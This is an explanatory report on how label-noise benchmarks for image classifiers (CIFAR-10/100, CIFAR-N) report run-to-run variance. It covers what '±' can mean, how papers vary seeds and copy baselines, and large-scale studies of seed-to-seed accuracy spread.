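# Run-to-run variance and small margins in noisy-label benchmarks

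## What is a noisy-label benchmark, and what does "mean ± standard deviation" say?

A noisy-label benchmark tests how well a machine-learning method performs when some of its training labels are wrong. The usual task is image classification. Training adjusts a neural network's weights until its outputs match the labels on a large set of images, where each label names a class ("cat", "truck"). Researchers then count how often the network picks the right class for new images. A known share of the training labels is wrong, but the test images keep their original labels, so "label noise" in this literature means errors in the training set only.

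Careful annotation is expensive, and image collections from the web contain many labelling mistakes. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) lists an estimate of 38% wrong labels for Clothing1M, a set of about a million clothing photographs. Networks are flexible enough to memorise such errors. They tend to fit the correctly labelled images first and the wrong labels later, and their accuracy on new images drops as they fit the wrong labels. In *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026), a small network trained with cross-entropy, the standard training objective, reaches 90.44% accuracy with clean labels, 58.07% when 40% of the labels are random errors, and 19.19% when 80% are. Many methods try to prevent this drop. Some change the training objective so that a wrong label affects the weights less, while others look for images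 whose labels seem wrong and remove or relabel them. The benchmarks are used to rank these methods against each other.

### The images

Most papers use two small datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which Krizhevsky describes in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Of these images, 50,000 are for training and 10,000 for testing, with 1,000 test images per class. CIFAR-100 has the same size and split but 100 classes, so each class has 500 training images and 100 test images. Its classes are grouped into 20 superclasses, such as "fish" and "trees".

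Accuracy is the percentage of the 10,000 test images that the network classifies correctly. Each image accounts for 0.01 percentage point, so a lead of 0.1 point is ten images.

### How the labels go wrong

CIFAR labels are close to error-free, so researchers have to add the noise. They describe it with a transition matrix $T$, whose entry $T_{i,j}$ is the probability that an image of true class $i$ gets label $j$. The noise rate is the share of labels that are wrong.

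**Symmetric noise** spreads label errors evenly across the wrong classes. With $K$ classes and noise rate $\epsilon$, a label stays correct with probability $1-\epsilon$ and changes to each of the other classes with probability $\epsilon/(K-1)$. At 80% noise on CIFAR-10, a cat image keeps the label "cat" with probability 20% and gets each wrong label with probability 8.9%, so "cat" is still the most common label among cat images. At 90% noise, every label has probability 10%, so the labels carry no information about the true class. Papers still report results at that level. *Holistic Reliability Propagation* (Mao, Peng and Gu, 2026), for example, lists one method at 89.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 90% symmetric noise. The code behind such results probably draws each replacement label from all ten classes, including the correct one. A tenth of the replaced labels would then still be correct,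 and the real error rate would be 81%.

**Asymmetric noise** imitates confusions between similar classes. *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (2026) gives the common mapping for CIFAR-10: bird becomes airplane, deer becomes horse, truck becomes automobile, and cat and dog are swapped. The stated rate usually applies within the affected classes. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026), for example, "40% asymmetric" means that 40% of the labels in each affected class are wrong. Since the CIFAR-10 mapping affects five of the ten classes, only 20% of all training labels are wrong. Another version relabels each class as the next one in the list, so a 40% rate makes 40% of all labels wrong. *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (2026) uses a different mapping that swaps deer and horse, whereas the common one only changes deer to horse. It also gives a typical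 range of settings, with symmetric noise at 20, 50, 80 and 90% and asymmetric noise at 40%.

**Instance-dependent noise** depends on the image as well as its class, so an ambiguous image of a cat can be more likely to get a wrong label than a clear one. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) describes a common method, which gives each image its own probability of a wrong label, projects the image's features onto random vectors to get a distribution over the classes, and draws the label from that distribution. *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* uses a simpler approximation, which splits the training set into 50 groups and gives each group its own random transition matrix.

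None of these recipes specifies the exact labels. Two researchers who both apply 40% symmetric noise to CIFAR-10 will corrupt different images unless they share a file or the same random draw. The particular set of wrong labels is called the noise realisation, and it can affect the result. Wei and colleagues report often seeing conflicting comparisons between methods because of this randomness.

### CIFAR-N: labels from people

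Partly for that reason, Wei and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to label the CIFAR training images afresh. For CIFAR-10N, 747 people took part, and three of them labelled each image. For CIFAR-100N a single worker labelled each image, choosing first a superclass and then a class within it. The test images did not change. The two datasets together go by the name CIFAR-N, and they contain these label sets:

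| Label set | Where each label comes from | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N Aggregate | majority vote of three workers; a random one of the three if all differ | 9.03% |
| CIFAR-10N Random 1 | first worker's answer | 17.23% |
| CIFAR-10N Random 2 | second worker's answer | 18.12% |
| CIFAR-10N Random 3 | third worker's answer | 17.64% |
| CIFAR-10N Worst | a wrong answer, if any of the three is wrong | 40.21% |
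| CIFAR-100N (fine) | one worker's choice among 100 classes | 40.20% |
| CIFAR-100N (coarse) | the same worker's choice among 20 superclasses | 25.60% |

The Worst set is an artificial stress test. A single worker was wrong about 18% of the time, and the error rate reaches 40% only because the selection keeps a wrong label wherever one exists. "Wrong" here means only "different from the official label". For example, some CIFAR-100 photographs show a man holding a flatfish. The official label is "flatfish", so a worker who answered "man" is counted as wrong.

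Human labeling mistakes cluster in ways that synthetic noise generated class by class does not reproduce. To check this, Wei and colleagues grouped the images in each class by visual similarity and compared how errors were distributed across the groups for human labels and for synthetic labels with the same average transition matrix. The patterns differed far more than chance would explain, with a p-value of about $10^{-36}$. For comparing methods, though, the most useful property of CIFAR-N may be that its label files are public and fixed, so everyone who uses a given set trains on the same wrong labels.

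### Runs and seeds

Training is partly random. The network starts from random weights and receives the images in random order, and the program usually crops or flips them at random to add variety (augmentation). A run is one complete training, from initialisation to final evaluation. The random seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, so changing it nearly always changes the accuracy slightly. Even the same seed does not guarantee the same result. *Error bars*, a set of University of Edinburgh course notes, points out that rounding differences on graphics processors can matter as much as a new initialisation.

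The seed controls different things in different experiments. In *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination* (2026), it also determines which training labels become wrong, so the spread between runs includes variation in the label noise. The labels in a CIFAR-N label set are fixed, so the seed cannot change which ones are wrong.

*Step-E* (2025) is unusual in reporting the accuracy of every run. On CIFAR-100N, its ordinary baseline (the existing method used for comparison) scored 42.9, 42.9 and 44.1% with seeds 13, 21 and 42. A method named Self-Paced scored 44.4, 43.8 and 43.0% with the same seeds. Self-Paced leads by 1.5 points with seed 13 but trails by 1.1 with seed 42, so a comparison using only one seed could favor either method. The paper's own method scored between 49.4 and 51.0%, well above every run of the other two.

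### Four meanings of "±"

Most papers do not print single runs. They print a mean and a number after a "±", and the number can be any of several things. Suppose that five runs of a method give accuracies of 91.8, 92.0, 92.1, 92.3 and 92.3%. For accuracies $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the mean is

$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i ,$$

which here is 92.1. The sample standard deviation measures the spread of single runs around the mean:

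$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})^2}$$

The deviations from the mean of 92.1 are −0.3, −0.1, 0, 0.2 and 0.2. Their squares add up to 0.18. Dividing by 4 gives 0.045, and the square root of that is the standard deviation, 0.21. A sixth run would typically differ from 92.1 by about 0.2 points.

The divisor is $n-1$ because the deviations are measured from the mean of these same five runs, which lies closer to them than the method's true average does. Dividing by $n$ would understate the spread. Here, 0.18 divided by 5 is 0.036, and the square root is 0.19. Dividing by $n$ gives a standard deviation 11% smaller than dividing by $n-1$ with five runs, and 18% smaller with three. Both versions are in use, partly because software defaults differ. NumPy, the standard numerical library for Python, divides by $n$ unless the user sets an option, whereas Matlab's variance function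 divides by $n-1$.

A reader who wants to compare methods cares less about the next run than about how well five runs pin down the method's average. That is the job of the standard error,

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} ,$$

here 0.21 divided by √5, or 0.095. If someone repeated the whole five-run experiment many times, the resulting means would scatter by about this much. More runs shrink the standard error, though slowly, since halving it takes four times as many. They do not shrink the standard deviation, which is a property of the method and its training conditions; they only estimate it better.

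"Mean ± one standard error" looks like a range that should contain the true average, but it is a weak one. According to *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics*, it is a 68% interval for large samples and only a 58% interval for a sample of three. The 95% confidence interval is wider:

$$\bar{x} \pm t \cdot \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The multiplier $t$ depends on the number of runs, because $s$ is only a rough estimate when there are few of them. NIST (2015), the US standards institute, tabulates $t$ by "degrees of freedom", here $n-1$. It is 4.30 for three runs and 2.78 for five, and falls towards 1.96 as the number of runs grows. For the example, the interval is ±0.26 (2.78 × 0.095), or 91.84 to 92.36. If the runs are independent and roughly normally distributed, intervals built this way contain the true average in 95% of experiments. The true average is the average over endlessly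 many runs under the same conditions, so the interval doesn't account for variation in anything the five runs held fixed, such as the noise realisation.

Many people remember the rule as "two standard errors". *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean* (Habibzadeh, 2025) applies it to blood-sugar readings from 36 people, where it works well. With five runs it gives ±0.19, which is too narrow and happens to equal exactly the standard deviation with divisor $n$.

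The same five runs can therefore appear in a table in four ways:

| Quantity after the "±" | Entry |
|---|---|
| standard deviation, divisor $n-1$ | 92.1 ± 0.21 |
| standard deviation, divisor $n$ | 92.1 ± 0.19 |
| standard error | 92.1 ± 0.095 |
| 95% confidence interval | 92.1 ± 0.26 |

The largest figure is nearly three times the smallest. Wei and colleagues state in their caption that they report the standard deviation of five runs. Not every paper is this explicit, and the University of Edinburgh notes warn students about that. NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, tells authors in its 2026 paper checklist to make clear whether an error bar is a standard deviation or a standard error, how they calculated it and which sources of variation it captures. Authors may answer "No" if they give a reason.

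### Margins of the same size

The distinction matters little when methods differ by ten points, as new methods and plain cross-entropy often do. At 80% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, the better of the two new objectives in *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* scores 64.68%, some 45 points above cross-entropy. But a new method also has to beat recent ones, and those margins are smaller. The two objectives score 64.68 ± 2.05 and 64.54 ± 2.09 over three runs, and the paper describes them as "slightly outperforming" an earlier method at 64.21 ± 1.92. The larger lead is 0.47 points, less than a quarter of the standard deviation, and the 95% interval for the 64.68 alone is about ±5 points. On the Aggregate labels of CIFAR-10N, the best new result is 90.10 ± 0.08 against 90.04 ± 0.19, a lead of six test images. Other gaps in the paper are much larger, such as 60.32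 ± 0.28 against 56.72 ± 0.93 on CIFAR-100 with 40% asymmetric noise.

Intermediate cases are harder to interpret. Mao and colleagues report 96.4 ± 0.13 on CIFAR-10 with 20% symmetric noise, averaged over three runs, and call it slightly ahead of a rival at 96.0. The table's caption does not define the "±". If 0.13 is a standard deviation, the 95% interval for their mean is ±0.32; if it is a standard error, the interval is ±0.56. The lead of 0.4 points exceeds the first margin but not the second, and neither margin includes the uncertainty of the rival's 96.0, which the table gives without a "±".

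## How many runs do noisy-label papers report, and what do they vary between runs?

The nine method papers compared below usually report three or five runs, but two give no number. Several do not specify whether the wrong labels change between runs or only the network's random initialization. The nine papers were hand-picked, so they can show that a practice exists but not how common it is. Four of them, published between 2018 and 2022, are included because later papers adopted their practices and copied their results. A fifth, from 2021, reports its results with unusual care. The other four, from 2023 to 2025, represent recent practice, though four papers are few for such an active field.

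### Where five runs and the last ten epochs come from

Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, trained two networks side by side. Each network picked the images on which its error was small, since those probably had correct labels, and passed them to the other for training. The team ran every experiment five times, trained for 200 epochs (passes through the training images), and reported test accuracy averaged over the last ten epochs. They may not have been the first to use five runs or ten-epoch averaging, but the two appear together in later work.

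Averaging accuracy over the last ten epochs makes sense with noisy labels, because accuracy late in training shows whether a method prevents the drop that memorisation causes. Averaging also smooths out small jumps between epochs.

*DivideMix* (2020) reports two test accuracies instead of one. "Best" is the highest at any epoch, and "Last" is the average over the final ten epochs. The method separates training images whose labels are probably correct from those whose labels are probably wrong, and ignores the labels of the second group. On CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric noise, plain cross-entropy scores 79.4% for "Best" and 57.9% for "Last", while DivideMix scores 94.6% and 94.4%. The gap between the two figures shows how much memorising wrong labels reduces accuracy, although choosing the epoch by its test accuracy also inflates "Best" somewhat. The tables contain no "±", and the paper's description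 of the experiments doesn't give the number of runs.

*Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) introduced ELR, which adds a term to the training objective that keeps the network's predictions close to its earlier ones. The paper's first table compares ELR with other changes to the objective and gives the mean and standard deviation over five noise realisations. The second compares a stronger version, ELR+, with DivideMix and gives no standard deviations. The ELR+ score relies on held-out training data, while DivideMix's figures are its best test accuracies, and the paper describes the results as possibly "not … completely comparable". An extra column therefore gives the best test accuracy for ELR+ too, which is 95.8% instead of 94.6% on CIFAR-10 with 20% symmetric noise.

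*Robust Training under Label Noise by Over-parameterization* (2022) also reports spread for only some of its results. Its method, SOP, learns a separate correction for each training label. The paper gives standard deviations over five "independent runs" for plain SOP, but only single figures when it compares the stronger SOP+ with DivideMix and ELR+ on synthetic noise. Readers therefore get the least information about spread for the strongest methods, whose scores are closest together.

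Later papers kept these conventions. *Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) proposed Robust LR, which blends each given label with the network's own prediction. Chen, Cheng and colleagues report both the best and the last-ten accuracy, and they say that this follows previous work. *CA2C* (Sheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trains two networks by different rules and uses five runs and the last ten epochs, as Han and colleagues did. *Variational Rectification Inference for Learning with Noisy Labels* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents VRI, a method that uses a small set of clean images to learn how to correct the training signal. It applies the last-ten average to one of its datasets.

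The last two papers in the sample are *Step-E*, which names its three seeds, and *Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence Loss for Learning with Noisy Labels* (Englesson and Azizpour, 2021). The second proposes GJS, a training objective that rewards a network for giving the same answer to altered copies of an image. In the table, a dash means that neither the captions nor the description of the experiments gives the information, though an appendix or the published code may.

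| Method | Runs | Meaning of "±" | What changes between runs | Accuracy | Baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-teaching, 2018 | 5 | – | – | last ten epochs | rerun |
| DivideMix, 2020 | – | no "±" | – | best, and last ten epochs | partly copied |
| ELR, 2020 | 5 (ELR+ against DivideMix: –) | standard deviation (ELR+ against DivideMix: no "±") | noise realisation | – (ELR+: validation-selected, and best) | mostly copied |
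| GJS, 2021 | 5 | standard deviation | noise realisation, initial weights, data order | – | rerun on CIFAR |
| SOP, 2022 | 5 (SOP+ against DivideMix: –) | standard deviation (SOP+ against DivideMix: no "±") | "independent runs" | – | mostly copied |
| Robust LR, 2023 | 3 | no "±" | noise realisation, initial weights | best, and last ten epochs | copied |
| CA2C, 2025 | 5 | no "±" | random seed | last ten epochs | mostly copied |
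| Step-E, 2025 | 3 (CIFAR-10N: 1) | standard deviation | random seed; the labels are fixed | – | rerun |
| VRI, 2025 | – | – | – | last ten epochs on one dataset | at least partly copied |

### What changes from run to run

Only the papers on GJS and Robust LR state that each run used both new wrong labels and new initial weights. *CA2C* uses the phrase "different random seeds", which doesn't specify whether the seed also determined the wrong labels.

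Deviations from different papers are hard to compare because the runs may not vary the same things. On CIFAR-10 with 20% symmetric noise, SOP reports 93.18 ± 0.57 and ELR reports 91.16 ± 0.08. SOP may be less stable, or the two sets of five runs may have varied different things. ELR's caption mentions new noise realisations, while SOP's mentions only that the runs were independent.

Some papers also copy deviations from earlier papers. The ELR paper took its figures for an older method, Forward, from a 2018 paper by Zhang and Sabuncu, including 8.99 ± 0.58 on CIFAR-100 with 80% symmetric noise. The 2022 SOP paper reports the same 8.99 ± 0.58 under a caption that describes every entry as the result of five independent runs. A reader would naturally assume that one team produced the whole table under one protocol.

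### What the missing numbers hide

A result reported without a run count or deviation could come from a single lucky training run. This hardly mattered for DivideMix in 2020, because it beat its closest rival by 12 points on CIFAR-100 with 80% symmetric noise. It matters more for the papers that followed, whose leads over DivideMix's figures were much smaller. On CIFAR-10 with 20% symmetric noise, SOP+ has 96.3% against DivideMix's 96.1%. On Clothing1M, the ELR paper calls ELR+ "slightly superior" to DivideMix at 74.81% against 74.76%, a difference of five images in a test set of 10,000.

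*Step-E* uses three seeds on CIFAR-100N but only one, seed 42, on CIFAR-10N. Its method scores 85.3% on CIFAR-10N against 83.9% for ordinary training, and the abstract presents this as an improvement. On CIFAR-100N, the paper's baseline varied by 1.2 points between seeds, so a 1.4-point gap between two single runs is weak evidence of an improvement. The spread may well be smaller on CIFAR-10N, but measuring it would take more than one seed.

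Three or five runs are better than one, but they give only a very rough estimate of the spread. If accuracies follow a normal distribution, a 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation extends from 0.6 to 2.9 times the reported value with five runs, and from 0.5 to 6.3 times with three. For example, the SOP paper reprints Wei and colleagues' results for plain cross-entropy on CIFAR-10N. On the three Random label sets, whose error rates all lie between 17% and 18.2%, the standard deviations over five runs are 0.65, 1.79 and 0.61. One stray run among the five would explain why the second is almost three times as large as the others, and nothing obvious about that label set does.

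Some papers also print a deviation for the new method but omit it for some of the copied baselines. Sun and colleagues do this in their table for flip noise, where all the mislabeled examples of a class get the same wrong label. On CIFAR-10 with 40% flip noise, they report 93.27 ± 0.2 for VRI and 92.48, with no deviation, for its rival MSLC. The ±0.2 covers only the variation in VRI's result, so it understates the uncertainty of the comparison. Readers can't assume that MSLC's spread is similar. The same paper prints deviations for most methods on CIFAR-10 with 40% instance-dependent noise, and they range from 0.3 for Co-teaching to 2.1 for ordinary training.

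Copying results by hand also introduces errors. SOP's result on CIFAR-100 with 60% symmetric noise was 60.26 ± 0.41 in the original paper, but the VRI paper lists it as 60.06 ± 0.4. This 0.2-point error is as large as SOP+'s lead over DivideMix above.

An undefined "±" can mislead more seriously, as *Co-teaching* shows. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Han and colleagues report the same configuration twice, once in the main comparison and once in a study of the method's settings. The two entries are 97.25 ± 0.03 and 96.97 ± 0.07 with 20% symmetric noise, and 91.32 ± 0.06 and 91.55 ± 0.08 with 50%. The first pair differs by 0.28 points, four times the larger "±". If the "±" were the standard deviation over five independent runs, two five-run means would almost never differ by that much. Perhaps it measures something narrower, such as the variation over the last ten epochs, or perhaps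 each batch of five runs shared one noise realisation and the second batch had a different one. The paper doesn't give enough detail to tell. Either way, ±0.03 greatly understates the method's full run-to-run variation.

### What bold type means

In most of these tables, bold marks the highest mean in a column, whatever the spread. On CIFAR-100 with 80% symmetric noise, SOP's bold 30.20 ± 0.63 leads the 29.78 ± 0.56 in the ELR paper by less than either deviation. Sheng and colleagues bold the best five-run mean and print no deviations. In their results, CA2C's 40.97 on CIFAR-100 with 80% symmetric noise leads the next method by 0.23 points. (The paper calls this dataset "CIFAR100N", but its noise is synthetic, unlike the human labels of CIFAR-N.) On Web-Car, a set of car photographs from image search, CA2C also leads by 0.23 points, 89.11 to 88.88, but the paper's text gives its accuracy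 as 88.93, which would reduce the lead to 0.05.

Sometimes the bold figure isn't the highest. In the VRI paper's flip-noise table, VRI's 65.04 on CIFAR-100 at 40% noise is bold, although a method called FSR has 66.03 with the same network.

Englesson and Azizpour put in bold every method that Student's t-test could not distinguish from the best one. The test weighs the gap between two means against the spread of the runs. Their description of the experiments doesn't give the significance level. They reimplemented every competing objective in one shared setup, gave each the same tuning budget, and trained five networks per entry. The shared setup alone raised plain cross-entropy to 91.63% on CIFAR-10 with 20% symmetric noise, from 86.98% in the ELR paper.

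Bold marks every method that the test did not clearly separate from the best, so a column can have several bold entries. For CIFAR-10 with clean labels, the bold entries range from 95.75 to 95.91%, and GJS has the highest mean. At 80% symmetric noise, an objective called SCE has the highest mean, at 80.68 ± 0.42. GCE is also bold, at 79.19 ± 2.04, while GJS is not, at 79.11 ± 0.31. GCE and GJS have nearly equal means, but GCE is bold because its runs vary so much that its 1.5-point deficit to SCE could be chance.

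More runs also allow statistical tests that are uninformative with only five. *A Topological Signature of Learning under Noisy Labels* (Sun, Mo and colleagues, 2026) studies how wrong labels change a network's internal activity and does not propose a training method. The main experiment uses eight networks, trained with different seeds, at each of two noise levels. Within each network, it compares a geometric measure between images with wrong labels and images with correct ones. The differences are tested with an exact paired Wilcoxon test, which uses their signs and ranking. When all eight differences have the same sign, the p-value is 2/2⁸, or 0.0078. With the customary five runs, the smallest possible p-value is 2/2⁵, or 0.0625, so the test cannot reach the usual 5% level. The paper uses only three seeds for one of its comparisons on CIFAR-100.

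### What a run costs

Papers probably report so few runs mainly because of computing time. *DivideMix* reports that training once on CIFAR-10 takes 5.2 hours on a single Nvidia V100, a data-centre graphics processor. The paper's main CIFAR results cover nine combinations of dataset and noise. If CIFAR-100 takes as long as CIFAR-10, running each combination once would take about 47 hours, and running each five times would take almost ten days.

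Baselines take even longer to run. The same paper lists 4.3, 6.0 and 8.6 hours for three rival methods, so running each of them five times in all nine settings would add 35 days. A laboratory with eight such processors could finish the whole programme in under six days, but that leaves out tuning, failed attempts and the other baselines. Copying published figures avoids most of this computation. Reviewers can also encourage copying. Englesson and Azizpour added copied results for DivideMix and ELR+ on WebVision, a set of web images, because reviewers asked for them, and noted that this departed from their otherwise systematic analysis.

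Training time varies widely between methods. The SOP paper reports 0.9 hours on a V100 for ordinary training, 1.0 for SOP, 2.1 for SOP+ and 5.4 for DivideMix. VRI takes nearly six hours for 160 epochs, at the 2.2 minutes per epoch that Sun, Wei and colleagues report. Methods that change only the training objective are fast enough to repeat often, which helps explain how Englesson and Azizpour could train the 560 networks in their CIFAR table, which covers eight objectives in 14 settings with five runs each.

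Computing time doesn't explain every missing run or standard deviation. *Step-E* reports about 14 seconds per epoch for ordinary training and 19 for its own method on an RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card. At 60 epochs, that is 14 and 19 minutes per run. Two more seeds on CIFAR-10N for the baseline, the new method and the clean-label comparison would have taken about an hour and a half. Robust LR and CA2C used three and five runs per entry, respectively, but printed only the means. Adding the standard deviations would have required no further runs.

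## How much does accuracy change when only the random seed changes?

On clean CIFAR-10, the accuracy of a well-trained network varies between seeds with a standard deviation of about 0.15 to 0.2 points. Three or five runs are too few to measure this variation properly, but several researchers have trained the same network hundreds or thousands of times. They used correct training labels, so applying their results to noisy-label benchmarks takes some care.

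### Thousands of runs on clean labels

Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 different seeds, for 30 seconds each. Accuracy averaged 90.02% and ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%. Picard also trained 500 networks for twice as long. Their accuracy stopped rising after about 25 epochs, and the spread between seeds did not shrink after that, so longer training would probably not have removed the spread.

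Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, trained a similar nine-layer network 60,000 times at each of several training lengths. At the longest, 64 epochs, accuracy averaged 94.42% and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points. Weak networks can vary far more. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, analysed a public collection of 1,000 small networks that differ only in their seeds and average just 48.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

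| Training | Runs | Mean accuracy (%) | Standard deviation (points) | Best minus worst (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picard, short | 10,000 | 90.02 | 0.23 | 1.82 |
| Picard, long | 500 | 90.70 | 0.20 | 1.27 |
| Jordan, 4 epochs | 60,000 | – | 0.56 | 6.6 |
| Jordan, 16 epochs | 60,000 | – | 0.19 | 1.7 |
| Jordan, 64 epochs | 60,000 | 94.42 | 0.15 | 1.4 |
| Knopov and Shvai, small network | 1,000 | 48.7 | 1.36 | – |

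The last column depends heavily on the number of runs. If accuracies are normally distributed, the best and worst of five runs differ by 2.3 standard deviations on average, and the best and worst of 10,000 differ by 7.7. Picard's gap of 1.82 points is 7.9 standard deviations, about what one would expect from so many runs.

The accuracies of the small networks in the last row are not normally distributed. A tenth of the networks fall at least 2 points below the median, and the worst falls 8 points below it. Five runs would have a 77% chance of including none of the worst 5% of seeds, so their standard deviation would usually be too small.

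### Does a lucky seed make a better network?

Picard concluded that some seeds are intrinsically better than others. Jordan tested this by splitting the 10,000 test images into odd-numbered and even-numbered halves and scoring every network on both. If some seeds produce better networks, the networks that do well on one half should also do well on the other.

After 64 epochs of training, networks that did well on one half of the test set were hardly more likely to do well on the other. Judging by the spread, the best quarter of runs on the first half must have beaten the average there by about a quarter of a point, but on the second half they beat it by only 0.02 points. The best network on the first half was not above average on the second. After short training, networks that did well on one half did tend to do well on the other.

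Jordan's explanation is that a network's errors on different test images are almost independent. Every run classifies the easy images correctly, while the results on borderline images depend on the seed. For example, 36.2% of the 64-epoch runs classified test image 776 correctly, and 60.7% did so for image 796. If the two outcomes are independent, 21.97% of the runs (0.362 × 0.607) should get both right. The actual share was 21.83%. Among the roughly 50 million pairs of test images, only five deviated from independence by more than 2 percentage points.

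This makes it possible to calculate how much accuracy should vary through luck alone. Let $\varepsilon_i$ be the share of runs that misclassify image $i$. For a single run, the outcome on that image is a biased coin flip, with variance $\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$. (Variance is the square of the standard deviation.) Variances of independent outcomes add up, and dividing the number of errors by $n$ test images divides its variance by $n^2$, so the variance of the test error is

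$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i).$$

An image contributes the most variance, 0.25, when half the runs get it right, and none when every run gets it right or every run gets it wrong.

For the 64-epoch networks, the formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points. A simplified test set with the same average accuracy and predicted spread would have 9,022 images that every run classifies correctly, 138 that every run misclassifies, and 840 that each run has an independent 50% chance of classifying correctly. The number of errors would then have a standard deviation of √(840 × 0.25), or 14.5 images.

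### How much does true quality vary?

The observed standard deviation was 0.149 points, slightly more than 0.145. Jordan uses the difference to estimate how much the networks vary in true quality, meaning the accuracy they would have on an endless supply of new images of the same kind. The estimate of that variance is

$$\hat{\sigma}^2 = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(\text{observed variance} - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)\right).$$

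The factor $n/(n-1)$ is practically 1 here. The rounded figures give 0.149² − 0.145² = 0.00118, whose square root is 0.034 points. Jordan's unrounded figure is 0.033. The variance of true quality is one-twentieth that of test accuracy.

The same calculation gives a very different answer for the 4-epoch networks. Independent errors would produce a standard deviation of 0.22 points, but the observed one is 0.56, which implies that true quality varies with a standard deviation of 0.52 points. The seed therefore affects the true quality of networks that have not finished training.

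The result for full training also holds for other networks and another dataset. Jordan trained 1,000 larger networks on ImageNet, a much bigger image collection, and estimated a standard deviation of 0.034 points in true quality, compared with 0.118 points in measured accuracy. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024) repeats the comparison for a very fast training method, with 10,000 runs per setting. In every setting, the variance in true quality was at most one-fifth of the variance in test accuracy.

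### Predicting the spread from the error rate

The formula above requires each image's error rate over many runs, which nobody has for a typical published method. Jordan derives a shortcut from a property called class-wise calibration. If training is calibrated in this way, then, for example, 30% of the images that 30% of runs classify as cats really are cats. Earlier work found this to be approximately true of neural networks.

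With two classes, the shortcut is exact under that assumption. Suppose a share $q$ of runs puts an image in the first class. By calibration, the image belongs to that class with probability $q$. A run is then wrong with probability $q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q)$. The variance of the outcome between runs is $q(1-q)$, exactly half of that. Averaged over all images, the variance is half the error rate, so the variance of the test error is approximately

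$$\frac{\text{err}}{2n},$$

if true quality varies little. Jordan checked the formula on 511 two-class tasks, made by dividing the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups in different ways, and it predicted the spread almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.996$).

With $k$ classes, Jordan proves only a lower bound on the variance, $\text{err}/(nk)$. Under the same assumption, the part of the variance that comes from independent errors is also at most $\text{err}/2n$. This is because, if a share $q_c$ of runs chooses class $c$ on an example, half the expected error minus the expected variance is $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c q_c(1-q_c)(1-2q_c)$, which is never negative.

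For Jordan's 64-epoch networks, the error rate is 5.58%, $n$ is 10,000 and $k$ is 10. The lower bound on the variance is 0.0558/100,000, which gives a standard deviation of 0.075 points. The upper bound is 0.0558/20,000, which corresponds to 0.167 points. The observed standard deviation of 0.149 points is close to the upper bound, probably because the choice for most borderline images is between two classes.

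Picard's long runs had an error rate of 9.3%, at which independent errors alone can produce a standard deviation of up to 0.22 points. The observed standard deviation was 0.20. For the short runs, the limit was just over 0.22 and the observed value was 0.23. This much spread could therefore occur with little or no difference in quality between seeds.

### Why luck still affects comparisons

If all seeds give equally good networks, someone who just wants a good classifier can train once. Someone comparing two methods on the CIFAR-10 test set can still be misled, because the published test accuracy can vary between seeds even when the networks' true quality doesn't. Suppose two methods are equally good and both have Jordan's standard deviation of 0.149 points. If each is run once, their test accuracies will differ by at least 0.2 points about a third of the time.

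Choosing the best of ten runs gives a test score that is on average 0.23 points above the mean, but a true quality only about 0.01 points above it. Picard points out that such selection can happen unintentionally. Researchers who adjust a method by trial and error get a new random draw with each change, even when the change does nothing. Conferences then select again from thousands of submissions, partly by their scores.

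Averaging over runs reduces the effect of luck, even if we don't know how much of the spread comes from true quality. Knopov and Shvai show that when all runs share a test set, the ordinary standard deviation between runs correctly estimates the total variance on that test set. Standard errors calculated from it are valid for comparing methods' average accuracy on those images. More runs on the same test set cannot establish whether the same method would win on other images.

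Using the same seeds for both methods probably helps little, because even a tiny change at the start of training can make two networks differ almost as much as a new seed does. Jordan varied the initial weights, the data order and the augmentation separately, with 4,000 runs for each condition. After 64 epochs, varying the initial weights alone gave a standard deviation in accuracy of 0.158 points, against 0.160 when all three varied. Jordan also compared two networks that differed only in a single weight, multiplied by 1.001 at the start of training. After 128 epochs, they disagreed on 5.14% of the test images, compared with 5.19% for networks with entirely different seeds.

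A new training objective changes far more than one weight, so two methods with the same seed should soon follow unrelated training paths. Knopov and Shvai provide limited direct evidence from another task, recognising unfamiliar images, with only two seeds per method. The scores that two training methods gave to the same images had a correlation of 0.878 when the methods shared a seed and 0.876 when they didn't.

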